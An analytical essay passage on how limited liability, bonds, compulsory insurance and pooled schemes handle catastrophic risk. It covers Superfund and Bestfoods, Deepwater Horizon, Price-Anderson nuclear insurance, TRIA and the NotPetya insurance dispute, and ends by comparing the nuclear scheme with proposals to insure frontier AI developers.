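In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) measured what happened when this protection became stronger. The 1980 Superfund law lets the American government make the owner or operator of a toxic site pay to clean it up. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator. In seven of the eleven regions studied, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some regions, just had the power to. In the other four, a parent was liable only if it had abused the legal separation, for example to commit fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods*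 that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself. The ruling gave parents in the seven stricter regions more protection and changed little in the other four.

Akey and Appel compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, including plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. After the ruling, subsidiaries in the seven regions released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than those elsewhere. For subsidiaries of publicly traded companies, the increase was about 17%. Plants without a parent company didn't pollute more, which suggests that the ruling caused the increase, not some other change in those regions.

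The affected plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care. They became 15% to 17% less likely to reduce pollution by improving their equipment or production process, while their output and employment hardly changed. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, which were more likely to go bankrupt. Investors seem to have understood that the case mattered to parent companies, since shares in parents with many plants in the seven regions rose by about 1% more than those of other parents around the time of the court hearing.

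The exact size of the pollution increase is doubtful. Nearly 85% of the observations show no ground pollution. Zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logs. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that this common method can even get the sign of an effect wrong. They reanalysed data from six published papers on patents or toxic releases, and in three of them the sign depended on whether they used this method or a sounder one. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, cite Akey and Appel's paper as a prominent example of the log approach.

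Two of the findings are not affected by this problem because they are based on yes-or-no records. Plants took fewer steps to reduce pollution, and those with publicly traded parents became about 3 percentage points more likely to release any given chemical into the ground. The ruling probably increased pollution, but the figure of 5% to 9% is less reliable.

A company can also leave dangerous work to independent businesses. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that make workers ill many years after exposure. A small contractor may have closed by the time its former workers fall ill, which leaves them nobody to sue. Changes to liability rules in the early 1970s made it more attractive to spin off this kind of work. From a regression analysis of small companies entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980, Ringleb and Wiggins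 estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. This evidence is indirect because the data don't include founders' reasons for starting their companies, and anything else that favoured small companies in hazardous industries could inflate the estimate. The analysis also doesn't show that the new companies were less careful than the old ones.

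More recently, Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman tracked hundreds of thousands of individual oil wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. As NBER reports, about 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to small companies. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not changed hands. The gap was widest for wells that one small company had sold to another.

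Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. Small companies often have lower running costs and can keep an old well profitable for longer. Sellers also choose which wells to sell, so the sold wells may already have been harder to plug. But a large company that would have to pay for plugging a well can clearly gain by selling it to a small one that won't.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at a well owned mainly by BP destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. Oil poured into the sea for 87 days. It was the largest marine oil spill in American history, and BP, the company responsible, was one of the richest in the world.

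The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made companies pay the full cost of removing spilled oil, but capped their liability for other damage, such as the lost income of fishermen and hotels, at $75 million per offshore spill. The cap did not apply to a company that had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP waived the cap, which probably would not have protected it anyway, because a federal judge found in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent.

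By early 2018 BP put the total cost, including clean-up, compensation and penalties, at about $65 billion, more than 800 times the cap. Tax deductions reduced the cost to shareholders. In 2016, when BP's estimate was about $62 billion, it expected the after-tax cost to be about $44 billion.

BP's American-listed shares fell by about 55% in ten weeks, from around $60 to $27, losing roughly $100 billion of market value. Boeing's shares fell far less after either 737 MAX crash. Investors openly discussed whether BP would go bankrupt, but BP suspended its dividend, sold tens of billions of dollars of assets and survived. By the end of 2010, its shares had regained about half of what they had lost.

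Before the spill, investors valued BP at about $190 billion, so the bill came to roughly a third of the company's value. BP could pay it, even though it was about 15,000 times the value Boomhower puts on one contaminated water source. Many of the Texas drillers could not have paid for a single water source. As in Shavell's model, the important factor is the size of the harm relative to the company's assets.

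If a company worth $1 billion had drilled the same well, its owners would have lost at most $1 billion. A federal oil spill fund could have paid up to another $1 billion, and victims and taxpayers would have borne most of the rest. In 2010 some senators introduced a bill to raise the cap from $75 million to $10 billion. Opponents blocked it, arguing that only the largest companies could then afford to drill offshore. Boomhower's results suggest that this might not have been so bad, since the companies that left the industry in Texas included those with the worst records.

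BP had almost $200 billion to lose, but it still took risks that led to the spill and that a judge later called grossly negligent. A company that can pay for the damage it causes has the right financial incentive, but its managers still have to notice the danger and act on it.

### Bonds, compulsory insurance and parent liability

Governments have used bonds more than any other remedy for oil and gas wells. Bonds suit wells because plugging costs are predictable and fall within a fairly narrow range, but the amounts required have lagged far behind those costs. Texas last changed its amounts in 1991, according to the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. In the 2015 fiscal year, Texas collected $3.7 million from bonds and spent $11.8 million on plugging, according to the industry group TIPRO (2023). *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), by the campaign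 group Environment Texas, says that bonds covered less than 16% of the spending that year, about half the share implied by TIPRO's figures. Both sources indicate that most of the money had to come from elsewhere, and a regulatory fee on oil and gas production brought in $12 million. Such a fee makes the industry pay for its orphaned wells, but it charges careful and careless companies alike.

Other governments have also required bonds that were too small. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. On federal land, the average bond in 2019 was $2,122 per well, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Reform Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*. The federal government has since raised the minimum bond to $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state, which covers seven wells at the average cost of $71,000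 each cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026).

Raising bond amounts further can drive out small companies that would have operated safely and at a profit, because sureties charge for their own costs as well as for expected losses. Sureties can also refuse to issue the bonds. When the federal government proposed larger bonds for dismantling old offshore equipment, an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2023) argued that the industry was unwilling to underwrite them. The piece opposed the rule and may have overstated the difficulty, but a surety does have to be able to pay if the operator fails. Federal law requires companies to show that they can cover between $35 million and $150 million for offshore spills. The upper figure is about a quarter of 1% of what Deepwater Horizon cost BP.

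Compulsory insurance has a similar limit. If no insurer will sell the cover, the requirement is either useless or amounts to a ban on the company's activity. In the 1980s Congress wanted companies that handled hazardous waste to prove that they could pay for pollution, which they could do by buying insurance. Then the market for pollution insurance collapsed. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, written in 1987, reports that the government had abandoned its work on such requirements for the companies that produced the waste.

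Making parent companies liable would undo the advantage that *Bestfoods* gave them and make it harder to avoid liability by putting a dangerous plant in a poor subsidiary. But a parent can pay only as much as its assets allow. Akey and Appel list three large companies that faced Superfund claims: Lyondell Chemical ($4.8 billion), Asarco ($3.6 billion) and Chemtura ($2.1 billion). All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of what it had claimed.

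Very large liabilities can make regulators less willing to enforce them. *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this problem in coal, oil and gas companies that owe more for clean-up than they can pay. If regulators demand the money, the company goes bankrupt and the state becomes responsible for the clean-up, so they don't press for payment. The company then has good reason to keep its nearly exhausted wells and mines running, because it would have to pay for the clean-up once they closed.

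## Nuclear power: capped liability and pooled insurance

Texas made small drillers buy bonds that many would rather have avoided. In the 1950s, by contrast, American electricity companies wanted liability insurance for nuclear reactors, but no insurer would sell them enough.

### Why no insurer would cover a reactor alone

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, and insurers were soon asked about liability cover of $50 million to $100 million. Butler, in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an insurer's 1959 account, recalls that a $5 million policy was then "a big deal". American and foreign insurers together could probably have provided at most $20 million.

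Insurers also had no past accidents to learn from. According to minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of nuclear power, an official named Mitchell told the commissioners that a catastrophe was so remote that nobody could calculate its probability or extent. In 1957 the commission published estimates anyway, most of them by staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some experts refused to estimate the annual chance of a major accident at a large reactor, while others gave figures from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Estimates of the harm from a complete meltdown ranged from no casualties to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, with property damage between $500,000 and $7 billion.

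In 1956 insurers responded by forming two pools, which had 246 member companies by 1959 and could together provide $60 million of coverage for one reactor. Members could insure reactors only through the pools, whereas earlier American pools, which had lost money, had let members keep the good risks and pass on the ones they didn't want. Insurers also excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary policies. This addressed the problem of correlated losses, because reinsurers, which insure other insurers, could commit money to the pools without fearing that the same accident would also bring claims through ordinary policies. Reinsurers supplied about 30% of the pools' capacity.

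But $60 million was less than 1% of Brookhaven's worst-case estimate. Congress filled part of the gap in September 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Operators of large reactors had to buy all the private insurance available, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act also capped everyone's liability at the resulting total of $560 million. If claims exceeded that, a court would divide the money among the victims, who would have recovered about 8 cents on the dollar after a $7 billion accident.

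### The layers today

In 1975 Congress began shifting the cost of nuclear accidents from taxpayers to the industry. It introduced a charge of up to $5 million per reactor that operators would pay only after an accident, according to a White House memo in the Ford Library. By 1978, if an accident had caused $560 million in damage, operators would have paid $315 million, private insurers $140 million and the government $105 million, according to a Supreme Court judgment published by Leagle. The government's share disappeared as more reactors opened, and Congress later raised the charge.

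The current figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurance pool, from premiums collected in advance | $500 million per site |
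| Charge after an accident | Operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same operators, about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Operators pay the second layer in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so that one operator's accident doesn't bankrupt the others. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

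For large reactors, the government guarantees the money below the liability cap, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026). Above the cap, Congress has committed only to consider whether victims need more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a similar structure for AI, therefore overstates this commitment when it says the government pays the top layer.

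The second layer charges careless and careful operators the same amount per reactor for harm outside the plant. Suppose a company's only reactor has an accident that costs exactly $16.3 billion. The company pays at most $166 million, about 1% of the total. Its insurers pay $500 million, and the owners of the other 94 reactors pay about $15.6 billion. A company worth $10 billion would have far more to lose, and so a stronger incentive to prevent the accident, if it had to pay for it alone.

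The company would also lose the reactor and years of income from it, which is probably the bigger deterrent. It would have to clean up the site too. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC worried that owners might not be able to afford the cleanup, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site.

### Why the operator pays for everyone's mistakes

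Under Price-Anderson, the operator's insurance and the shared fund pay for a reactor accident even if the designer, the builder or a company that supplied a valve was at fault. Butler gives the example of an aeroplane that accidentally crashes into a reactor, whose owner would also be covered. Many other countries go further and let victims sue only the operator, which lawyers call channelling.

Channelling helped to get reactors built, because a small valve maker could never have insured itself against a meltdown. It also lets insurers provide more cover with the same money, because they don't have to set aside separate sums for the operator, the designer and each supplier against the same accident. Victims don't have to work out which company was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, operators must also give up most of their legal defences, which makes their liability close to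 strict.

But channelling protects rich suppliers as well as poor ones. In 1975 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected that it shielded Westinghouse and General Electric, which designed reactors and could have paid for a good deal of damage. A designer that will never pay for an accident has less reason to look for flaws, although operators can still refuse to buy its reactors.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

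The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to the largest payments in the scheme's history. Insurance adjusters were already handing out money when the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. The money covered evacuated families' living expenses, and the adjusters asked families to return any they didn't spend, which some did. The pools also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million in private insurance available at the time.

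No American accident has ever used up the first layer of insurance. The system worked quickly and well for a modest accident, but other operators have never had to pay the charge, and Congress has never had to decide how to handle a larger loss.

Japan sets no limit on what a nuclear operator owes after an accident, but it requires only ¥120 billion (about $750 million) of insurance or other security for a large reactor. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi to release radioactive material. Their owner, TEPCO, could not pay the victims, so the state set up a body to give it the money. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) puts the grants received before 23 July 2026 at ¥11.5 trillion (about $72 billion), nearly 100 times the required security. TEPCO had by then asked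 for money 171 times, and it announced further assistance in each of the next four months.

TEPCO's shareholders also bore losses. Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026), a summary of TEPCO's latest recovery plan, puts expected compensation at ¥13.67 trillion, compared with a market value of about ¥1 trillion. The company still pays no dividend, and shareholders face dilution when the state-backed body converts and sells its stake. Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Cut 3.1-T.-Yen Costs over 10 Yrs under New Biz Plan* (2026) reported that the plan, which the government approved in January 2026, also includes ¥3.1 trillion of cost cuts over ten years. Japan's nuclear companies are supposed to repay the grants through yearly contributions. Japan therefore improvised something like the American second layer after the accident, with the state lending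 the money in the meantime.

In Shavell's terms, TEPCO's assets limited its liability in practice, although the law set no cap. The uncapped rule still helped victims, because it gave them a claim to full compensation that the state then chose to honour. Victims of a similar accident in America could be worse off. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for releases from three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, while damages to the public from Fukushima have exceeded $90 billion.

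Several other countries have the same gap between what an operator owes and what it must be able to pay. Germany sets no limit on liability but requires only €2.5 billion of security. Sweden and Switzerland require €1.2 billion. France caps liability at €700 million and Canada at C$1 billion. The American fund is much larger than these because it draws on so many reactors.

### How big is the subsidy?

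Critics of Price-Anderson see the cap as a hidden subsidy because reactor owners don't have to buy insurance against the worst accidents, which makes nuclear electricity look cheaper than it is. The value of the subsidy depends almost entirely on how likely those accidents are. If an accident the size of Fukushima cost $90 billion, the cap would leave about $74 billion uncovered. The missing cover would be worth about $740,000 a year for each reactor if the annual probability of such an accident were one in 100,000 per reactor, the top of the range that experts gave in 1957, but only $74 if it were one in a billion.

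Economists have published very different estimates:

- In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress increased the industry's share in 1988.
- In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation and got about $2.3 million for the later period.
- In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

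The estimates for the period after 1988 therefore differ by a factor of more than 30, even before adjusting for inflation. Horst, in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, also aims to correct earlier work on the size of the subsidy. The lower figures seem more plausible given what operators pay for insurance, which averaged about $1.5 million per site in 2025. But none of them is based on a reliable probability for the worst accidents.

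The subsidy from capped liability doesn't necessarily make operators careless. The cap weakens the incentive to prevent accidents only for a company that could pay more than $16.3 billion, and few could. Sharing the bill among all operators probably weakens that incentive more, because it limits what even a rich company pays for its own accident. The cap mainly affects how much of the loss falls on victims and taxpayers.

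Some free-market critics argue that the liability limits led to too much caution. AIER (2026), an American research institute, regards the limits as a special government favour and says they let the NRC set safety standards in place of insurers and markets, resulting in costly overdesign.

Opponents also challenged the cap in court. In 1977, a federal judge sided with people living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina. The judge ruled that the cap irrationally placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977). The Supreme Court reversed the ruling a year later because it considered a guaranteed fund a fair substitute for the right to sue a company that might run out of money early on.

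Supporters today similarly argue that the scheme gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that it has earned the government modest net revenue. That is true so far, but any insurer of rare disasters makes money until a disaster happens.

### Insurers as inspectors

Defenders also argue that the scheme makes reactors safer by giving private insurers a reason to inspect them. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) runs the only pool that sells nuclear liability cover in the United States. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how ANI's specialised engineers regularly inspect plants and share their recommendations with operators. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, covers damage to the plants themselves. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute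 of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Trout thinks this works because ANI has little competition. Most insurers hesitate to fund safety research that rivals can copy, or to make demands of clients who can leave. Reactor operators have to buy liability cover and have no other insurer to turn to. They also have reason to welcome inspections of other companies' plants, since all operators would help pay for an accident at the worst-run reactor in the country.

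The premiums themselves can't give operators much incentive to improve safety. A 20% surcharge would cost an average site $300,000 a year, which is trivial for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity. According to Trout, ANI's surcharges also track ratings from the NRC and INPO, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers discover for themselves.

The most relevant research is historical. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) traces the partnership between government, insurers and power companies from the 1950s to the present and examines its effect on safety. A history like this can show what inspectors did and how the rules changed, but not how many accidents the insurers prevented, because every commercial reactor had both private insurers and a federal regulator, leaving no comparison group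 like the one Boomhower found among Texas drillers. INPO's effect is also hard to isolate because it appeared just as federal regulators were reacting to Three Mile Island. Trout's account of the inspections draws heavily on Gudgel's earlier dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), so the two aren't independent sources.

### Trout's version for AI

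Trout proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI companies. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The model's developer would be strictly liable to outsiders for these events, up to a legal cap, and nobody else would be liable. Developers would have to carry insurance.

Trout argues that a liability cap invites less carelessness than it seems to, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If the cap were set well above that limit and insurance were compulsory, more money would be available than under unlimited liability. Trout says premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it only to make them do less.

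Compulsory insurance is also meant to correct for overconfidence. The companies that push ahead fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, a version of the winner's curse. A yearly premium makes them pay for the risk even if they underestimate it. In later work Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few large developers for catastrophes only. The law would bar a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, because such an insurer would add no money and no outside opinion of the risk.

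Covering $200 billion would be difficult. One company can buy only about $20 billion of commercial cover. If five AI companies shared the remaining $180 billion as reactor operators do, each would owe $36 billion. Alphabet or Microsoft might manage that over several years, but a loss-making start-up probably could not. An AI catastrophe might also lead governments to shut down similar systems everywhere, so the companies would lose their income just when they had to pay. Reactor operators face the same danger, but there are more of them and each owes much less. Trout leaves losses that no private insurer could cover to a separate plan for a government insurer.

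### Where reactors and AI models differ

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It acknowledges Kapoor's objection that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, have central control and clear physical limits. It replies that it is comparing AI with power stations. But power stations also have physical limits, and the insurance scheme depends on them.

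Because a reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, engineers in 1957 could estimate the worst case, even though their estimates of its probability differed by a factor of 10,000. The Brookhaven report's worst case of $7 billion in property damage is about $80 billion in today's money, which is close to what Fukushima has cost. The match is partly luck, since the reactors and the countries were different. Still, insurers in the 1950s had a plausible upper limit on losses, which nobody has for AI. Insurers have dealt with missing loss records before, so the lack of an upper limit is a better reason to consider AI risk new.

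Reactors are also fixed in place. The NRC can refuse a licence to any operator without insurance, and inspectors can visit every plant in the scheme. A compulsory AI insurance law would need a similar point of control, and it would be hard to enforce against a developer that moved abroad. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, neither the company nor its insurer can inspect or switch off every copy.

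Exclusive liability is harder to justify for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear insurance covers theft and sabotage, but an operator can protect a reactor with guards and fences. Outsiders can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and use it to attack someone. If only the developer is liable, those outsiders owe the victims nothing unless the law makes an exception for attackers.

American electricity companies were mostly regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could help another plant run more safely without losing customers. AI companies, by contrast, compete for the same customers and staff, and a safety inspector from a shared insurer would see secrets that a company's rivals want.

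Tran (2026) adds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI can cause many kinds of harm, often across several countries, whereas a nuclear accident has a clear location and relatively identifiable victims. Tran also questions why taxpayers should back AI companies whose products are not clearly public goods. Deciding when the scheme applies would also be harder for AI than for nuclear power, where officials can measure radiation outside a reactor's fence to tell whether a release is severe. Trout suggests defining a Critical AI Occurrence by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat or the people and infrastructure affected. An insurer and a developer might well disagree about whether an event that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe counts as a Critical AI Occurrence.

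## Terrorism and cyberattacks: when insurers withdraw cover

In the 1950s American insurers excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary policies before any of them had paid for a meltdown. They tried to stop covering terrorism and cyberattacks only after a disaster of each kind showed how much they had already agreed to pay.

### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer can comfortably cover a risk when many people face it, the losses are accidental, and past records show roughly how often they happen and what they cost. The insurer must also be able to survive its worst year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that insurers must profit reliably at premiums customers will pay. House fires meet all of these conditions. A fire rarely spreads beyond a few neighbours, so a bad year in one town has little effect on a national insurer's total claims.

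Terrorism and cyberattacks fail several of the conditions, and the most damaging failure is that their losses are correlated. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. It expects about 10 claims, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, there will usually be between about 7 and 13, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%. An insurer that collects $10,000 per policy and keeps another $10 million in reserve can pay its claims in almost any year.

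Now suppose that all 1,000 customers rely on the same piece of software, which fails for all of them or none. The insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer now needs about $990 million on top of its premiums to cover the worst case. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the price of a policy rises from about $10,500 to nearly $60,000. Few customers would pay that to cover a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so the risk becomes uninsurable even though everyone agrees on its probability.

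Most real risks fall between these extremes. If there are n policies, each with a probability p of a claim, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of claims (the usual measure of spread) is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

Here ρ is 0 if claims are independent and 1 if everyone claims together. Even a tiny correlation makes a large difference:

| Policies sold | Expected claims | Spread if ρ = 0 | Spread if ρ = 0.01 |
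|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 995 |

When claims are independent, selling a hundred times as many policies cuts the spread in total claims from about 31% of the expected amount to 3%. With a correlation of only 0.01 between claims, the spread stays at about 100% however many policies the insurer sells, because each new customer adds more of the same risk. A few quiet years of records may not reveal a correlation that small.

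### After 11 September 2001

Standard commercial policies in the United States used to cover terrorism, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026). Then the attacks of a single morning, 11 September 2001, led to claims for buildings, aircraft, interrupted business and dead or injured workers. Reinsurers dropped terrorism as their contracts came up for renewal, and ordinary insurers dropped it too because they would have had to carry the risk alone. Terrorism cover all but disappeared, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026).

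Insurers still find terrorism hard to price. In the second of these articles, the insurance lobbyist Jimi Grande points out that terrorists look for weak spots and adapt to defences, while governments keep data on attempted attacks secret. Hurricanes also cause correlated losses, but their paths don't depend on where buildings are weakest.

After the loss of cover, construction projects soon went on hold because lenders would not finance a building without terrorism insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that aircraft were grounded too. Refusing to insure a dangerous factory may at least stop a dangerous activity, but here the lack of cover mostly stopped people from building offices.

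In November 2002 Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). It requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, which businesses can decline. In return, the government pays part of any very large loss. The government charges insurers no premium for this protection, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* explains how insurers and the government split losses from an attack. The government can certify an attack only if it causes at least $5 million in insured losses, and it pays nothing unless certified attacks cause at least $200 million in a year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its annual premiums for the kinds of insurance TRIA covers, and the government pays 80% of its losses above that.

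An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $1.2 billion in claims from an attack would pay the first $200 million itself. The government would pay $800 million of the remaining $1 billion, leaving the insurer with a total bill of $400 million.

If the industry's total losses are below a threshold, which was $42.7 billion in 2022, the federal government has to recover some of its payments from insurers in later years. Above the threshold, it doesn't have to. Once total losses pass $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers have to pay any more, according to a hearing summary published by InsuranceNewsNet. As with American reactors, no one is guaranteed to pay for the most extreme losses.

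### A temporary programme that became permanent

TRIA made terrorism cover available again. In 2017 about 78% of business policyholders bought it, paying $3.65 billion in premiums, according to Treasury data in an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. The government has never had to pay a claim, because no attack has met the conditions for payment.

The programme was supposed to last three years, but Congress has renewed it four times. According to a U.S. Treasury notice, one of its aims was to let the private market stabilise and build enough capacity to absorb future losses. A 2015 law shifted some of the burden to insurers by gradually raising the annual loss needed to trigger federal payments from $100 million to $200 million and cutting the government's share from 85% to 80%. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) sees little apparent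 success in developing a private replacement.

Insurers still relied on the federal programme when it lapsed briefly at the end of 2014, even though it had gone twelve years without a claim. They had already filed terrorism exclusions with state regulators in case it ended. According to Senator Crapo's office, these exclusions took effect automatically and made terrorism cover effectively unavailable across the country. Crapo was arguing for another extension, however, and the lapse was too short to show what insurers would have offered after a year or two without federal help.

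The current programme expires at the end of 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it, as IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* reported. On 28 September the Senate unanimously passed its own bill, which would extend the programme until 2034. Because the two bills differed, Congress still had to agree on a final version. An industry representative told Carrier Management (2026) that some insurers were already writing policies that allowed for another lapse.

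### NotPetya and the meaning of "hostile"

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through the networks of the American drug company Merck. It infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and eventually more than 40,000. It arrived through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Merck and other companies used to send tax data to the Ukrainian government. The attackers had broken into the systems of the small company that made the program. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but it left most victims unable to recover their data.

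The malware reached at least 64 countries. Its victims included Russia's largest oil producer, although some intelligence agencies have blamed the Russian government for the attack. Spreading customers across continents and industries would have given an insurer little protection, because the victims used the same software.

Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. Merck held 26 property policies that together covered up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. These were "all risks" policies, which cover any physical loss or damage they don't specifically exclude. They also expressly covered corrupted data and computer failures caused by malicious acts, but excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. In 2018, most of the insurers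 cited that exclusion and refused to pay. Their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible for the attack.

Merck sued and won. Eight insurers, with about $699 million still in dispute, appealed. They argued that the word "hostile" in the exclusion covered any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm. In May 2023 the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected this argument in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company*. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to an attack on an accounting software company and its civilian customers, whoever was behind it. Courts read exclusions narrowly because insurers write them. The trial judge had also said that these insurers knew cyberattacks, including those by governments, were becoming more common, yet had not changed the exclusion's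 wording.

Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, days before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2024). The terms are confidential, and no higher court has decided whether the exclusion applied.

Merck's expert traced war exclusions to eighteenth-century marine policies at Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors called syndicates insure risks under common rules. In an earlier case, about veterans exposed to the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam, the same New Jersey court had explained that insurers exclude war because the losses could be enormous and insurers can't predict them from the civilian accidents and deaths they use to set premiums.

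### Silent cover

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk. Merck's policies explicitly addressed damage to computers but did not specify whether a cyberattack by a foreign government counted as hostile action. With silent cover, an insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced or added up across its customers, and a customer may learn only after a disaster that the insurer reads the policy differently.

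Removing silent cyber cover took several years. According to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*, insurers had to work through property, marine, casualty and financial policies, adding exclusions and then sometimes restoring part of the cover. A 2019 Lloyd's bulletin sped up the process by requiring insurers to state clearly whether a policy covered cyber losses.

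In August 2022 Lloyd's issued a rule on state-backed attacks in specialist cyber policies. Its chief underwriting officer, Rachel Turk, explained the reasoning when she updated the rule in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024). A government may attack to disrupt another country, so the attack may be designed to cause widespread failure that insurers can't absorb. Turk acknowledged that some state-backed attacks don't pose this danger and that widespread failures can have other causes.

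Lloyd's sorted the clauses its syndicates were using into seven types. The table shows how four of these types would apply to a hypothetical New Jersey company with a specialist cyber policy after an attack like NotPetya. In this scenario, a foreign government launched the attack, which seriously impaired Ukraine's ability to function.

| Clause | Would it exclude the company's loss? | Status at Lloyd's |
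|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Yes, like every loss from a state-backed attack | Allowed |
| Type 2 | Yes, whether or not the attack was part of a war | Allowed |
| Type 3 | Only if the attack was part of a war | Allowed |
| Type 4 | No, because the company was outside the countries at war | Banned from January 2025 |

Type 5 is a variant of Types 2 and 3 with a different test for how serious an attack must be, and Type 6 covers temporary exemptions. Type 7 means a clause that breaks the rules or no clause, and Lloyd's banned it in new and renewed cyber insurance from July 2024. Syndicates can still cover cyberattacks that form part of a conventional war, but only explicitly, for example through a separate product.

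Clearer wording won't prevent every dispute, because someone still has to establish that a government was behind an attack. Merck and its insurers never agreed on that.

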